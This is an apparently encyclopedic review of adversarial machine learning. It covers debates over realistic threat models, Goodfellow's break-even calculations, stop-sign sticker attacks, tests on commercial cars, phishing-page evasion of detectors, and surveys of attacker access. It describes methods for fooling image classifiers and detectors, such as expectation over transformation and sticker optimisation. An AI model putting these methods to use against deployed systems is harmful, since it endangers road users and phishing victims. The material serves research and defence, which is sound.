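In the boxing example, a program compares uploaded video with the copyrighted broadcast. The viewers are on the attacker's side, because they want to watch for free and will put up with strange cropping or a wide border. Pirates already alter broadcasts this way, sometimes by filming a television screen. A person who posts intimate pictures to harass someone also has to preserve content, because the victim must stay recognizable, but the other viewers are neutral.

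In the face-recognition example, the faces of a group of people are on a list of banned visitors. Guards watch for masks and odd behaviour but do not know the banned faces. Any member of the group may try to get in, wearing any disguise that passes for an ordinary uncovered face. Nobody compares the disguised face with the real one, so it doesn't matter how much the two differ. A second non-suspicious example, a voice-assistant command hidden in a television advertisement, needs the extra assumptions that someone is in the room to become suspicious and that the device does not confirm the command aloud.

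Spammers often build an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. Malware authors can change their code in any way that keeps it working. A thief alone with a stolen phone has no human observer to worry about.

### No attacker who must stay invisible

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make a change people can't see, and found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from being harder to notice, because they can deny what they did or keep doing it for longer. But if an invisible change fails, they can make a more visible one or start from a different picture.

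Even if someone found a case that required invisibility, the ℓp norm would be a poor measure of how visible a change is. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it is a large change in every ℓp norm. Two pictures can also be equally far from an original under ℓ2 when one looks almost identical to it and the other looks badly damaged.

They also went through the scenarios that defence papers had cited, asking whether a person with that goal would choose a subtle perturbation. Usually an easier method would also fool the people involved:

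- A driver might alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. But people can review the photographs, and a clear spray that overexposes the plate would defeat them as well as the software.
- A fraudster might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who looks at the cheque will see the discrepancy, so ordinary forgery works better.
- An intruder might wear patterned glasses to pass a face-recognition checkpoint. A good prosthetic disguise would fool the guard too.

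They objected to the altered stop sign on similar grounds, since a vandal can simply knock the sign over.

These arguments rest on plausibility, and Gilmer and colleagues called their scenarios sketches. They had no data on how often attackers choose each method, and a single good example would overturn their finding about invisibility. The web-shop supplier who doctors product pictures to mislead AI agents is not such an example, because the supplier chooses the picture and shoppers never see an untouched version, so it only has to look unsuspicious.

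### The test set attack

In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs and waits for the model to get one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it works against any model that makes mistakes on its test set. Many defences increase the number of those mistakes, which makes the model more vulnerable to this attack.

Suppose model A classifies 95% of ordinary pictures correctly but 0% under attack within the budget, while for model B the figures are 87% and 50%. The probability that A gets 20 randomly chosen ordinary pictures right is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so an attacker who submits 20 such pictures has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. For B, the probability is 0.87²⁰ ≈ 0.06, and the attacker's chance is 94%. B does much better on the standard test of accuracy under attack, but this attacker is more likely to succeed against it.

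People with no apparent expertise have carried out something like this attack. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that says whether a picture contains a hot dog, posted pictures on Twitter that had fooled it, including ones of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that researchers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises the test error, and that anyone proposing such a defence must explain why the loss is tolerable.

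The test set attack finds some error, but not necessarily one the attacker can use. Someone who wants a specific forbidden photograph to pass a filter isn't helped if the filter misclassifies traffic cones. An attacker who knows the model's weights can successfully alter any picture within the budget against A, but only half of them against B. Which model is safer therefore depends on whether the attacker needs a particular error or will accept any.

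### A leading defence under looser rules

Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network to show how much the rules matter. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken the network within its stated ℓ∞ limit, which allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues replaced this limit with a version of the harasser's constraint, requiring only that the altered picture still clearly show the original digit.

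One attack changed only the background. It treated every pixel brighter than 0.7 as the digit, left a two-pixel margin around them, and set the rest to whatever values fooled the network. The digit stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. The changes were so large in every ℓp norm that any ε large enough to allow them would also allow pictures of other digits. No classifier could be right about every picture within that ε, so training against a larger ε would not solve the problem.

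The other attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle and tried again if that failed. It used no gradients and needed no knowledge of the network or its training data. The median number of tries before an error was six. If every line had the same chance of working, that chance would be about one in nine.

Neither attack contradicts the claims of Mądry and colleagues, since both ignore the limit they set. The result was expected, because other researchers had already fooled this network with changes that were small in other norms. But the attacks show that a high score under one norm is poor evidence of protection against a person who only has to preserve content. The background of a handwritten digit is easy to find automatically. In a photograph, an attacker might have to mark it by hand, but a motivated one could do so.

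### Goodfellow's dissent

The test set attack led most of the group to conclude that, if nobody knows what an attacker wants or can do, a classifier that makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed, and the paper includes a subsection with his view.

He argued that volume is usually irrelevant, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared between models. His example was the fast gradient sign method, which computes a single altered picture for a given picture and budget. A single point has no volume, yet the altered picture fools most undefended networks with very high probability, and anyone with the gradient can produce it immediately.

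He also objected to judging a defence only by its ordinary test error or only by its error under attack. The first assumes that attackers never appear, and the second that they always do. A designer should instead estimate how often they will appear. If a share *p* of inputs are attacks within the budget, the two invented models have these error rates:

$$\text{A: } 0.05(1-p) + p \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.13(1-p) + 0.5p$$

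The two are equal when *p* = 0.08/0.58 ≈ 0.14. Below about 14% attacks, A makes fewer errors, and above that B does.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a plot of this kind from a paper Goodfellow wrote with Kannan and Kurakin. The plot compared an undefended ImageNet network with one defended by adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to a picture and its adversarial copy. The defended network was the better choice if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. Another defended network on the plot was not the best choice at any attack rate, although it had higher clean accuracy than the first defended network and higher robust accuracy than the undefended one.

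The 7.1% figure began to look doubtful that same month, when Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released version of the defence. Its inventors had reported 27.9% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and the new attack cut this to 0.6%. Running the inventors' own attack for 100 steps instead of 20 had already lowered accuracy considerably. The inventors accepted the result but said their published figures came from different, unreleased models.

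A correction of that size can reverse the choice of model. If a stronger attack lowered B's robust accuracy from 50% to 1%, B would make fewer errors than A only when more than 89% of inputs were attacks. Goodfellow had warned in his 2018 keynote that a stronger attack could shift the break-even point. He added that the calculation treats the attack rate as fixed, whereas attackers may prefer weaker models. The method is a sound way to choose between models, but a reliable answer requires good estimates of robust accuracy and attack rate.

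### Finding one error and repeating it

Goodfellow (2019) took the dissent further in *A Research Agenda*, pointing out that the usual tests treat each input as an independent draw, but an attacker can find one mistake and submit it repeatedly. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a 2% error rate and the attacker may submit 10,000 pictures. On average, the attacker needs 50 tries to find an error and can then repeat it 9,950 times, so the classifier is wrong on 99.51% of them.

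Better ordinary accuracy barely helps against this attacker. To keep its error rate under attack to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000, and for many tasks the labels are probably too ambiguous to allow that. Adversarial training and certified defences do not help, because they leave the decision boundary fixed and some errors always remain.

Against A, an attacker needs 20 tries on average to find an error, and against B about eight. Over 10,000 inputs, each model would then be wrong more than 99.8% of the time. The gap between 64% and 94% therefore matters only if the attacker gets few tries. Goodfellow describes a guarded entrance where every failed attempt to fool the face recognition risks arrest. A low error rate deters intruders there, unless they can buy the same software and practise at home. A propagandist needs only one fake picture to get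 past a detector, and can test many by uploading them from anonymous accounts.

Goodfellow suggested that models should keep changing after deployment. As a minimal example, he described a classifier that stores every input and gives no answer if the same one appears twice, which forces the attacker to find a new error each time. He did not think this was practical. An attacker could alter the input slightly between attempts, and an attacker with a copy of the model could collect thousands of different errors in advance. An email filter built this way would also fail to classify a legitimate email sent to two people.

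Goodfellow has the better argument when attackers can easily retry. Gilmer and colleagues themselves cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model's test error was below one in 100 million. Their rule about test error is still useful when attackers lose a lot by failing, or when ordinary mistakes cause most of the harm.

### Two remedies

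Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers either to defend against realistic attackers or to give a more specific reason for continuing to study small perturbations, probably one unrelated to security.

The paper recommends that researchers who choose security start from at least one real system, and preferably from attacks that people have already made. It praises a spam filter built to withstand deliberate misspellings, which spammers were using at the time. The filter was not secure in the worst case, but it dealt with a common attack. The paper also recommends considering protections outside the classifier. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, and a phone can check the depth of a face as well as its appearance. A social media site might ban a user after the first forbidden upload, which would stop many people who needed six tries with random lines to get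 past the classifier.

Measuring progress is harder without a norm. No formula can decide whether a change preserves a picture's content, and the best available measures of similarity are neural networks, which an attacker might fool too. As a substitute, the 2018 paper proposed training a model without some families of transformations, then testing it on them. Testers could measure the result reliably, whereas many published worst-case figures had turned out to be wrong. The result would not show how the model does against the cleverest attacker.

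Two months later, Goodfellow and five others proposed a contest with looser rules in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). Models must tell birds from bicycles. Attackers know everything about a model and may submit any picture that a panel of people unanimously considers an obvious bird or bicycle. The model may abstain, but one confident mistake defeats it. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules require 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary pictures.

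The contest was to open once somebody had beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up round. Its project page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists an entry from December 2019 that scored 100% against all three when allowed to abstain on a fifth of the pictures. According to the page, the organizers are checking that entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The rules gave attackers realistic freedom, but nobody has a reason to attack a bird-or-bicycle classifier. By the standards of the July paper, the contest was still basic research, though it used a broader definition of error.

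Catherine Olsson, another of the contest's organizers, named the two courses in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). Olsson wrote that machine-learning experts usually know the difference but that journalists and policy specialists often miss it. An unsolved research problem can be worth studying because nobody can solve even a simplified version. A real-world threat model has to describe what somebody might do to a system in use. Small pixel changes clearly meet the first description, since no defence had made networks fully robust to them, but that doesn't establish whether they meet the second. A headline writer who presents the panda and the gibbon as a danger to the public confuses the two.

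### Small perturbations as a minimum requirement

Defenders of ℓp research often concede that real attackers have more freedom, but argue that a secure model should at least resist small changes. The idea predates the July paper. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) points out that "imperceptible" has no exact definition, but that any reasonable definition would include small ℓ∞ changes. Carlini and colleagues relied on the argument that resisting small changes is a minimum requirement in their 2019 testing guidelines. In *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise call ℓp robustness necessary but not sufficient.

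Mangal, Leino and colleagues give the fullest version of this reply in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). They argue that a mathematical proof of robustness needs an exact definition of which pictures count as similar, and that nobody can write one for similarity of meaning. If a second network judged similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once. They add that methods developed for ℓp changes can be adapted to other changes, such as rotations, by limiting the angle instead of the pixel values. They acknowledge that the practical effect of this research is unclear, because companies still deploy vulnerable models and few use certified defences.

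The claim of necessity assumes that a realistic attacker can do everything the ℓp attacker can and more. If so, a model that fails against the ℓp attacker also fails against the realistic one. The assumption holds for someone who uploads a digital file and knows the model's weights, but not for every attacker. Mangal and colleagues note the objection that the ℓp attacker is in one respect too powerful, because it needs complete control over the input. A person standing in front of a camera, for example, cannot raise one pixel by three brightness steps and lower its neighbour by two.

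Even when the logic holds, meeting a necessary condition may not improve security. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resisted small ℓ∞ changes better than almost any other model, but random lines still defeated it in a handful of tries. Blocking one attack does little to stop an attacker who has an easier one. If the defence also lowers clean accuracy, as B's does, ordinary users get more errors in exchange for protection that may not change what attackers achieve. The minimum-requirement argument is therefore a good reason to keep working on the problem, but it doesn't justify deploying a particular defence.

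Later papers have not always represented the 2018 challenge accurately. Cullen and colleagues, who also criticize exaggerated security claims, cite it to support the idea that the size of a certified region is a reliable proxy for how detectable an attack would be. Gilmer and colleagues had argued almost the opposite, that ℓp distance is a poor proxy for what people see.

### Small perturbations as basic research

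Few people object to studying small perturbations for what they reveal about networks rather than for security. Gilmer and colleagues recommended this themselves, writing that errors are worth removing if possible, whoever finds them. Goodfellow added in a footnote that such research might eventually help with the realistic kinds of security too.

Mangal and colleagues explain the scientific interest in adversarial examples with a thought experiment. One model recognizes dogs by looking at the dog. Another has seen many dogs with tennis balls and relies on the ball, so it labels a cat beside a tennis ball as a dog. They call the first model conceptually sound because it uses features people would accept as reasons for the label. An adversarial perturbation means nothing to a person but still changes the network's answer, so the network must be relying on something unsound, even if no one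 ever attacks it. Croce and colleagues add that robust models have proved useful for adapting networks to new tasks and interpreting what networks do, among other purposes.

Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many of the early defences, has made both points. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he says that an altered picture of a cat that a network labels as guacamole is "not a real threat" but points to something fundamental about how models behave. In slides from 2021, he urged colleagues to attack and defend real systems such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. He also wrote that he did not care whether a defence was robust, only "that we learn something new". By that standard, a failed defence can still be a contribution if researchers learn from its failure, and higher robust accuracy adds little if no one can explain it.

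## The altered stop sign, from photographs to commercial cars

Gilmer and colleagues thought the altered street sign was perhaps the most common scenario in the papers they criticized. In it, an attacker changes a stop sign slightly, so that people still read it correctly but a self-driving car doesn't stop. Researchers have since tested this on photographs, video and production cars.

### The sticker experiments

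In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign.

Stickers are harder to design than digital perturbations. The camera's distance and angle keep changing, the attacker can't alter the background, printers can't reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register a very faint change. The team looked for a pattern δ that minimizes

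$$\lambda\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS}(M\cdot\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)\right]$$

The mask *M* confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign. The first term keeps the pattern small, and the second penalizes colours that a printer can't produce. The third is the classifier's loss for the attacker's chosen label, *y*\*, averaged over many photographs *x*ᵢ of the sign. *T*ᵢ turns and scales the pattern to fit each photograph. To place the mask, the team first let the pattern cover the whole sign and noted where the changes concentrated. They then shaped the stickers to look like graffiti, which people tend to ignore.

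The researchers tested two classifiers of their own. LISA-CNN was a small network trained on 17 common American signs. In photographs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, it gave the stickered sign the label the researchers wanted every time. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The second network, trained mostly on German signs, gave the label they wanted in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the sampled video frames.

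Some of these attacks succeeded only narrowly. At five feet and 45 degrees, for example, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. But *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reports a replication in which LISA-CNN misclassified every stickered sign and chose the attacker's intended label 95.6% of the time.

The set-up was still far from a working car. The attackers had the networks' weights, nothing in the car acted on the output, and each picture was cropped to the sign by hand before it was classified. With rougher, partly random cropping, LISA-CNN gave the attackers' chosen label 70% of the time on average, and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. For the other network, the figures were 60% and 100%.

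### Distance and angle

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving camera would defeat such attacks. They altered pictures of stop signs with three existing methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them for YOLO, a widely used object detector. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres the figures were 28% and 27%, so the alteration had stopped mattering. (YOLO was by then missing most of the unaltered signs too, which left little room for an effect to show.)

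Lu and colleagues also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen. They describe one misreading, in which YOLO labelled the sign a sports ball for two frames. A car's camera records a sign many times as the car approaches, so they expected a majority vote over the frames to give the right answer.

None of their three attack methods took distance or angle into account. Many defences had likewise looked robust because the attacks used against them were not designed for the conditions of the test. Athalye (2017) replied about a week later in *Robust adversarial inputs*. He agreed that standard adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% made the classifier label it a cat again. But when he optimized the picture over many randomly rescaled, rotated and shifted copies, it fooled the classifier under all of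 these changes.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed this into a general method called expectation over transformation, which searches for an altered input *x*′ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y^*\mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\right]$$

Each *t* is a random change of view, and *d* measures how different the altered and original versions look after that change. The team altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the intended label 96.4% of the time. The team also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another incorrect object in 16 and a turtle in two. Making an alteration work across a wider range of views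 generally requires a larger change to the object.

Lu and colleagues were therefore right about the attacks they had tested, but a changing viewpoint was not a general protection.

### Classifiers and detectors

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues raised a different objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. A classifier labels a picture that consists mostly of one object, but a car needs a detector, which must first find the object in a whole scene and draw a box around it. Lu and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's own photographs and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

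They suspected that close cropping had made the original attack easier. Cropping a sign to its edges and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A real detector's boxes are imprecise, so the pattern would appear in a different position within the box each time. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune.

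Two groups fooled object detectors within two months. Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four sceptics, fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), including with physical objects, although they needed large changes. The sticker team reported success against YOLO in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017).

Fuller results followed from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their new attack lowered the highest stop-sign probability in any box anywhere in the picture, and they moved and rotated the sign at random during the search. They designed the pattern for a version of YOLO and then tested it unchanged on Faster R-CNN. These are the shares of video frames in which each detector missed the sign:

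| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

A poster covers the whole sign, so it gives the attacker more room than two stickers. The stickers transferred poorly outdoors, which matters for an attacker who doesn't know what software a car runs. The filming also began only 30 feet from the sign, which a car at 30 mph covers in 0.7 seconds. A car would normally have to start braking farther away. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether the attack could defeat a car's full control system.

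The successful patterns were also visible. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on Faster R-CNN, used changes that a person would probably notice, though they would still recognize a stop sign.

### Knocking the sign over

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone who wanted to cause a crash would use an adversarial sign, which takes expertise to make and may not work on the car's actual software. An attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Whatever the light or viewing angle, a car can't detect a sign on the ground as a working stop sign, and signs already get knocked over.

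They also argued that to make a car safe, its designers have to prepare it for missing and misleading signs, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Wind blows signs down, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them.

Altering a sign can still have advantages over knocking it down. Gilmer and colleagues conceded that less noticeable attacks are easier to deny and last longer. Every driver can see that a sign has fallen, and somebody will probably report it. If stickers look like graffiti, human drivers will keep stopping as usual and the sign may stay up for months. An attacker can also use stickers to make a car read a particular wrong sign, such as a higher speed limit, and a car designed to cope with missing signs will not necessarily reject a false one. The attacker could also put copies of the same pattern at many junctions,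 where they might fool every passing car with the same software.

Deniability is the most convincing of these arguments, because none of the crude methods offers it. The argument about many cars depends on how well the pattern fools different commercial systems.

Two members of the sticker team later took a view close to Gilmer's in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020). The paper draws on a full-access security review of deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. It concludes that unsophisticated attacks are more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. As an example of an attack outside the usual rules, it cites researchers who made a vehicle stop or leave its lane by projecting pictures of signs, pedestrians and lane markings. In the paper's tests on video, physical adversarial examples worked in some frames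 and failed in others, and it suggests using this instability to detect attacks.

### Tests on production cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) described the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. They worked in the automotive security unit of Harman, a car-technology company. Most commercial systems at the time could recognize only speed-limit signs, so most cars had no system that the famous stop-sign attack could fool.

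The Harman team therefore altered speed-limit signs. They saw only the system's final output, so they designed the changes using their own network and relied on them transferring to the car's system. They first guessed that fewer than 5% of the signs would work. They used only shades of grey, which made the changes look like wear or sun damage. They report that the signs consistently fooled the car's system in drive-by tests.

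*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes experiments in which misleading road markings caused Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic. This result is much more dangerous than a misread sign because it changed where the car went. By 2023, researchers were also asking for evidence of how attacks on object detectors affect the whole driving system, as in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023).

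Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of published sign attacks on commercial cars, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tried 30 attack combinations on four production vehicles. Two succeeded, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

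One likely reason is a design feature that earlier researchers had not considered. Three of the four cars remember a sign, once detected, until they have passed it. Lu and colleagues had assumed that a car would take a majority vote over frames, and so had the sticker team. The two rules can give opposite results. In the outdoor sticker test on YOLO v2, the detector missed the sign in 146 of 230 frames and found it in the other 84. Under a majority vote over the whole video, the attack succeeds. With a memory, a single detection could be enough to defeat it. (The detection must still come early enough for the car to stop, and YOLO often found the stickered sign only as it was leaving the camera's view.)

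The same memory should help an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one false detection could then persist. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a wall and a cupboard, and YOLO v2 detected nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) continue this work in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, looking for patterns that a recognition system mistakes for a real sign but that look harmless to people.

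Memory can't fully explain the failures, because the fourth car had none and was never fooled, while the car that was fooled twice had it. The manufacturers' networks may differ too much from the ones researchers designed the attacks for. Four vehicles are too few to settle this, but the results weaken the argument about attacking many cars at once. A pattern that works on one model may threaten every car of that model, but it will probably fail on most others.

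### Errors that persist across viewpoints

The sceptics also had a scientific interest in the outcome. In July 2017, Lu and colleagues wrote that an object that fooled a network from most viewpoints should reveal a lot about how networks represent patterns. If nobody could make one, they wrote, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity.

Their October paper explains why such an object would be puzzling. Pictures of a sign vary with the viewing distance and two viewing angles, so they form a three-dimensional family. If one pattern fools the network across that whole family, the errors persist continuously as the viewpoint changes, and it isn't obvious why they should. Training on many views of each object may teach a network to keep its label stable as the view changes, even when the label is wrong. Lu and colleagues thought it simpler to suppose that cropping had removed the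 changes in viewpoint.

Cropping can't explain the later results. A detector receives the whole scene, and cropping can't make the front of a turtle look like its back. It is still only a hypothesis that training makes wrong labels stable too, but the physical experiments show that some errors persist across a wide range of views. That fits poorly with the early guess that adversarial inputs are scattered like the rational numbers among the reals. The effect also occurs with household objects. When Eykholt and colleagues put one sticker on a microwave oven, a standard image classifier labeled it a phone in nine of ten photographs.

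Detectors also fail on road scenes that nobody designed to fool them. *ShapeShifter* shows ordinary photographs of stop signs that people read easily but the detector gets wrong, including signs with graffiti, in other languages or partly hidden by the weather. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving one object in the background sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects. Car makers have to deal with such errors even without an attacker.

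## What real attackers do to machine learning systems

Criminals already send spam, phishing pages and malware to systems that use machine learning, so these crimes are better evidence of how attackers behave than invented scenarios. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) followed up a remark, "real attackers guess", that people from industry kept making at a research seminar that July. The six researchers, four of whom worked at technology or security companies, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or from an attacker computing gradients.

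### Phishing pages that troubled a commercial detector

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to steal passwords or card numbers. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a security company's working detector, which is based on deep learning. The detector compares a picture of each page with stored pages from known brands and computes its confidence that the page is an imitation. The company treats high-confidence pages as phishing and low-confidence pages as harmless. Pages in between wait for a person to check them, and users can still open them in the meantime because the company doesn't want to block genuine sites.

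In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 web pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers blamed most of the failures on natural changes in web pages that the developers could not have predicted, which is an ordinary problem of generalization.

Two researchers then examined 100 of the other pages and tried to work out how each had confused the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints their counts, which overlap because some pages combined several tactics. The most common were writing the company's name in a different style (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Other pages left out the name or logo, stretched the logo, or added a background pattern. Phishers have used such tricks for decades. The researchers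 could only infer the tactics from the pages' appearance, and a blurred logo may be deliberate or just the result of careless copying.

A phishing page also has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled almost everyone, including computing experts, while others were easy to spot. Yuan and colleagues tested 470 people who knew the study was about phishing. Participants spotted the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages, so the tactics that helped against the detector may have lost the phishers some victims.

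Yuan and colleagues also made their own altered pages, using four kinds of change. Adding typing errors was the only change that made a page clearly easier to spot, and participants caught about 85% of those pages. They caught only 46% to 57% of the pages with a new background image, although that changes far more of the picture. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' objection that the size of a change is a poor measure of what people notice.

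### Attacking the whole system

Most papers on adversarial examples study attacks on a single model, but a spammer also has to get past the other defenses around it. Facebook's spam detector, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies, has four layers. The first layers block attacks that arrive in bulk, including those that need many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few messages reach. The system's response combines the results of several layers and is delayed. A spammer may not know that a model has judged the message, and so lacks the feedback that a query-based attack needs.

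Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems, found that the weaknesses often lay in the code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next model received an input it was never designed to handle. Making each model more accurate would not fix such errors.

The layers also made attacks harder. Evtimov and colleagues' attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the software and the model's weights. The paper therefore recommends that a system stop answering someone who has sent several suspicious inputs. It cites work factor, the long-standing principle in computer security that a defence should make an attack take more effort than it is worth. By that standard, a defence can be useful even if a patient attacker would eventually beat it.

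Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it needs. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal with little time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

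The same group reviewed papers from the four leading computer-security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of 1,549 papers, 88 concerned attacks on machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. In some papers, a "white-box" attacker had the training data as well as the model, and in others only the model. Apruzzese and colleagues object that the literature as a whole gives a poor picture of the systems that attackers face, though they do not dispute any individual result.

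### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked people who build AI systems what an outsider could see or change in those systems. Between April and July 2023, they recruited 271 respondents to an anonymous questionnaire through social media, online communities and personal contacts. About half had models in production, and about three quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America.

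Only 4.1% described a system that met the conditions for a white-box attack, with both the model and its inputs open to outsiders. For black-box attacks the figure was 34.6%. The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the smallest number of queries that each of 11 published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries | Systems allowing this many | Published attacks needing this many |
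|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on a range of query limits that is rare in practice. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on any system that allows more, and at least 24% of the survey respondents' systems allowed over 1,000.

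The survey measured access, which is only one condition for a successful attack. It may also understate what attackers can learn. Almost half of the respondents said they started from another organization's model and trained it further. If that original model is public, an attacker can use it to build adversarial examples that may transfer to the respondent's version.

Outsiders have especially little access to network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of an attack in a computer network's traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical there because attackers can't see the model or query it freely, and can't change one measurement of the traffic without affecting others. The paper considers simple changes, made without knowledge of the model, to be the most practical attack. *Evasion Adversarial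 Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion and stresses that modern models keep changing after deployment, which earlier reviews had ignored. An attack prepared against one version of a model may fail once the model is updated.

In the talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) counted more than 2,300 papers on attacks on machine learning models in six years. But in a survey he cited, almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models.

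### When a robust model is worth its cost

That lack of preparation may sometimes be reasonable. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, extend the kind of break-even calculation that Goodfellow had recommended by adding the cost of each error. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and an error under attack costs *c*ₐ. The two models cost the same when

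$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a p(1-A+z)$$

The left side assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The right side assumes, generously, that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to *z* = *Ap*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, robustness justifies losing at most 0.95 points of accuracy, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues also point out that robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

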